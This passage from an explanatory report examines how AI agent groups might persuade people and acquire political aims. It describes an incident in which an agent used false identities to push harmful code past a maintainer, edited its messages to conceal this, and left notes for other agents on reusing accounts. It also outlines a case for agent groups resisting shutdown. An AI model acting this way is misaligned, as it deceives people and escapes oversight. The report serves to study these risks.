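| Campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts with the campaign hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Even campaigners that knew only their goal re-shared mostly one another's posts, perhaps because the hashtag made teammates easy to recognise. Telling campaigners who their teammates were produced about three-fifths of the total rise in re-shares by ordinary agents, and the joint reviews produced the rest. The reviews combined performance data, discussion and a common strategy, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the record of past results. Better coordination did not bring the campaign a more varied audience.

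The ordinary users were language models, and campaigners made up a fifth of the population, a far larger share than most real campaigns could reach. In another simulation, *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) found no reliable advantage in spreading a message across several sources when the number of exposures was equal. That simulation also tested agents, and people may respond differently to a message that appears to come from several independent sources.

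*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation, with up to 100,000 agents. A hidden manager sends private guidance to campaign accounts, and the software traces each post from publication to its effect on simulated citizens. It then compares the citizens' views with those in a matching run without the campaign. This comparison isolates the effect of the campaign as a whole. Isolating the effect of coordination would require a run in which the same accounts campaign without the private channel. The citizens change their views by a rule the researchers set in advance, and they say the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

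### How well one AI system persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuading people, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

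The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
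| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half, and it then tied with the coached debaters.

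The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all conditions the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected money for the charity for years.

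Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The researchers also gave participants a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment and found no effect of either the AI or the human persuaders.

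### From one system to a group

Hackenburg and colleagues measured single AI systems in separate conversations, so any conclusion about groups is an inference. A group's most obvious advantage would be that it could hold repeated conversations with the same person. If one conversation leaves a shift of about two points, several might leave a larger one, and a shared record would let each agent continue where the last one stopped. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

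The experiment with the restricted AI is a reason for caution. Accounts that post short public comments can't put 37 claims into a private conversation, so the study is no evidence that each comment would persuade better than a skilled person's. A swarm's strength would then come from its numbers and the appearance of agreement, which the study did not test. The swarm would also have to reach people who had not agreed to a paid 14-minute chat, through platforms that may block its accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

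The findings on accuracy matter for message testing because a group of agents that keeps whichever messages change people's minds will keep false claims about as readily as true ones. A failed test can expose a false entry on a board about software, but a political campaign counts a false claim as a success if it persuades people.

### Drift while doing a task

Agents can use some of the methods of a campaign without anyone ordering one. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026. One agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to get harmful code into a public software project outside the test. It created several false identities and used them to press one of the project's volunteer maintainers to approve the change. When someone objected publicly, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them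 look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

According to Willison (2026), one of the false identities posed as an independent reviewer and endorsed the change. A single agent produced this small version of the false consensus that Schroeder and colleagues fear, and no one had instructed it to deceive. It was trying to finish its task, which a person's decision had blocked. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, uses the term "genie behavior" for such conduct, which fulfills a request in a way the person who made it never wanted.

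In the same incident, one agent also used GitHub, the site that hosted the project, as a shared space. It left public notes there offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and other material it had left on the site. Later agents found and used them, so a false identity can remain in use after the run in which it was created.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. All but two came from Mythos 5, which implies that about nine of its 43 runs were affected, but most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. The test conditions were also unusual, because AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" for that reason. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible by the intended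 route, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI cannot say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

### Political effects that nobody intends

Agents could treat public decisions in the same way as decisions about software. In a hypothetical case, a builder asks an agent to obtain planning permission, and the agent invents ten residents who write in support. If 20 builders' agents do this in a consultation that would otherwise receive 200 letters, half of the letters will be false. The agents need not know about one another. If one of them records on a shared board that the invented letters helped, others may copy the method, and the town will misjudge what its residents want, even though nobody set out to mislead it about their overall views.

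*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence governments both by voting and by being needed as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over most of this work, governments will have less reason to listen to citizens, even if no AI seeks power and every system does its assigned job. Businesses and cultural institutions could stop depending on people in a similar way.

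Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make it difficult for people to defend their interests using agents that serve them faithfully, because an organisation that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. This is a forecast, and it doesn't depend on agents having a shared channel, though such channels could speed up the shift away from human control by letting agents deal with one another without involving people.

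### From a shared task to a lasting aim

The argument that agents could develop political aims of their own does not assume that they start with any. It builds on behaviour that investigators have already seen:

1. Agents use a shared space to help one another with their tasks.
2. They discover that some resources, such as login details, help with almost any task, and begin to collect them for general use.
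3. The record passes these projects on to agents that had no part in starting them.
4. New agents adopt the group's priorities along with its notes.
5. The group comes to treat its own survival as an aim.
6. Because people can shut it down, the group tries to influence the people who make that decision, such as managers, regulators and eventually governments.

OpenAI's agents did the first three of these things in July 2026, though only over a few days. Some experimental evidence suggests that priorities can also pass from one agent to another. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated world to which researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian personality. When they gave this agent's memories to other agents but left those agents' personalities unchanged, the others' behaviour moved part of the way towards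 that of the authoritarian agent. This is a stronger intervention than a shared board, because the agents received the memories as their own, whereas a reader of a board can see that an entry may come from someone else.

The idea that a group would value its own survival comes from a theoretical argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that a system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it reach the goal. Influencing officials could likewise help a group with a lasting aim achieve it. In the takeover that Ajeya Cotra fears, governments and armed forces come to depend on AI systems that such a group already controls, so the group may not need to win an election or persuade the public.

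### Reasons to doubt lasting political aims

The groups observed so far worked on tasks that people had given them. Most agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so to learn about their grading, and an agent trying to pass a test has no obvious reason to influence who governs a country. In December 2025, Darius and colleagues wrote that no software agents set their own goals without an overall goal fixed by developers. The incidents of 2026 don't clearly contradict this, because the agents' projects began with assigned tasks, even when they strayed far from them.

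Political talk among agents is weak evidence of political aims. Agents on Moltbook often posted about politics, but their owners may have prompted them, and the agents seemed to have little influence on one another. To act politically, a group of agents would have to agree on what it wanted. Survival might appeal to all its members, but most political questions have no answer that would benefit them all, because they have thousands of different tasks and owners. Like a cartel, the group would also need lasting identities, assets and a way to enforce its members' promises.

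These groups dissolved when their runs ended, but this supports critics less than it seems to. Agents cannot continue after a company stops them, whatever they want, so the dissolution shows that the company still had control but reveals little about what the agents would have done with more time. METR also saw a later group find OpenAI's board again and resume some of its practices.

Even if each group is unlikely to develop such aims, there may be so many groups that at least one does. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a group that already shares projects has a 30% chance of taking each of the last three steps in the argument, given that it has taken the one before. Its chance of taking all three is 2.7%, and the chance that at least one of 100 independent groups does so is about 94%. But groups built on the same few models are not independent, so the true chance could be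 close to zero if those models lack the tendency.

Researchers could test for the missing steps without waiting for an incident. They could leave notes from an unfinished group project in a shared store, then start new agents with unrelated, harmless tasks. Agents that looked for useful facts and ignored the project would be using the notes only as a source of information. If they spent part of their budget on the project even though it couldn't help them, they would have adopted an aim from the notes as well. In another version, a simulated manager would announce that the store was about to close. The agents might carry on with their tasks, object openly, or try to deceive the manager to keep the store open.
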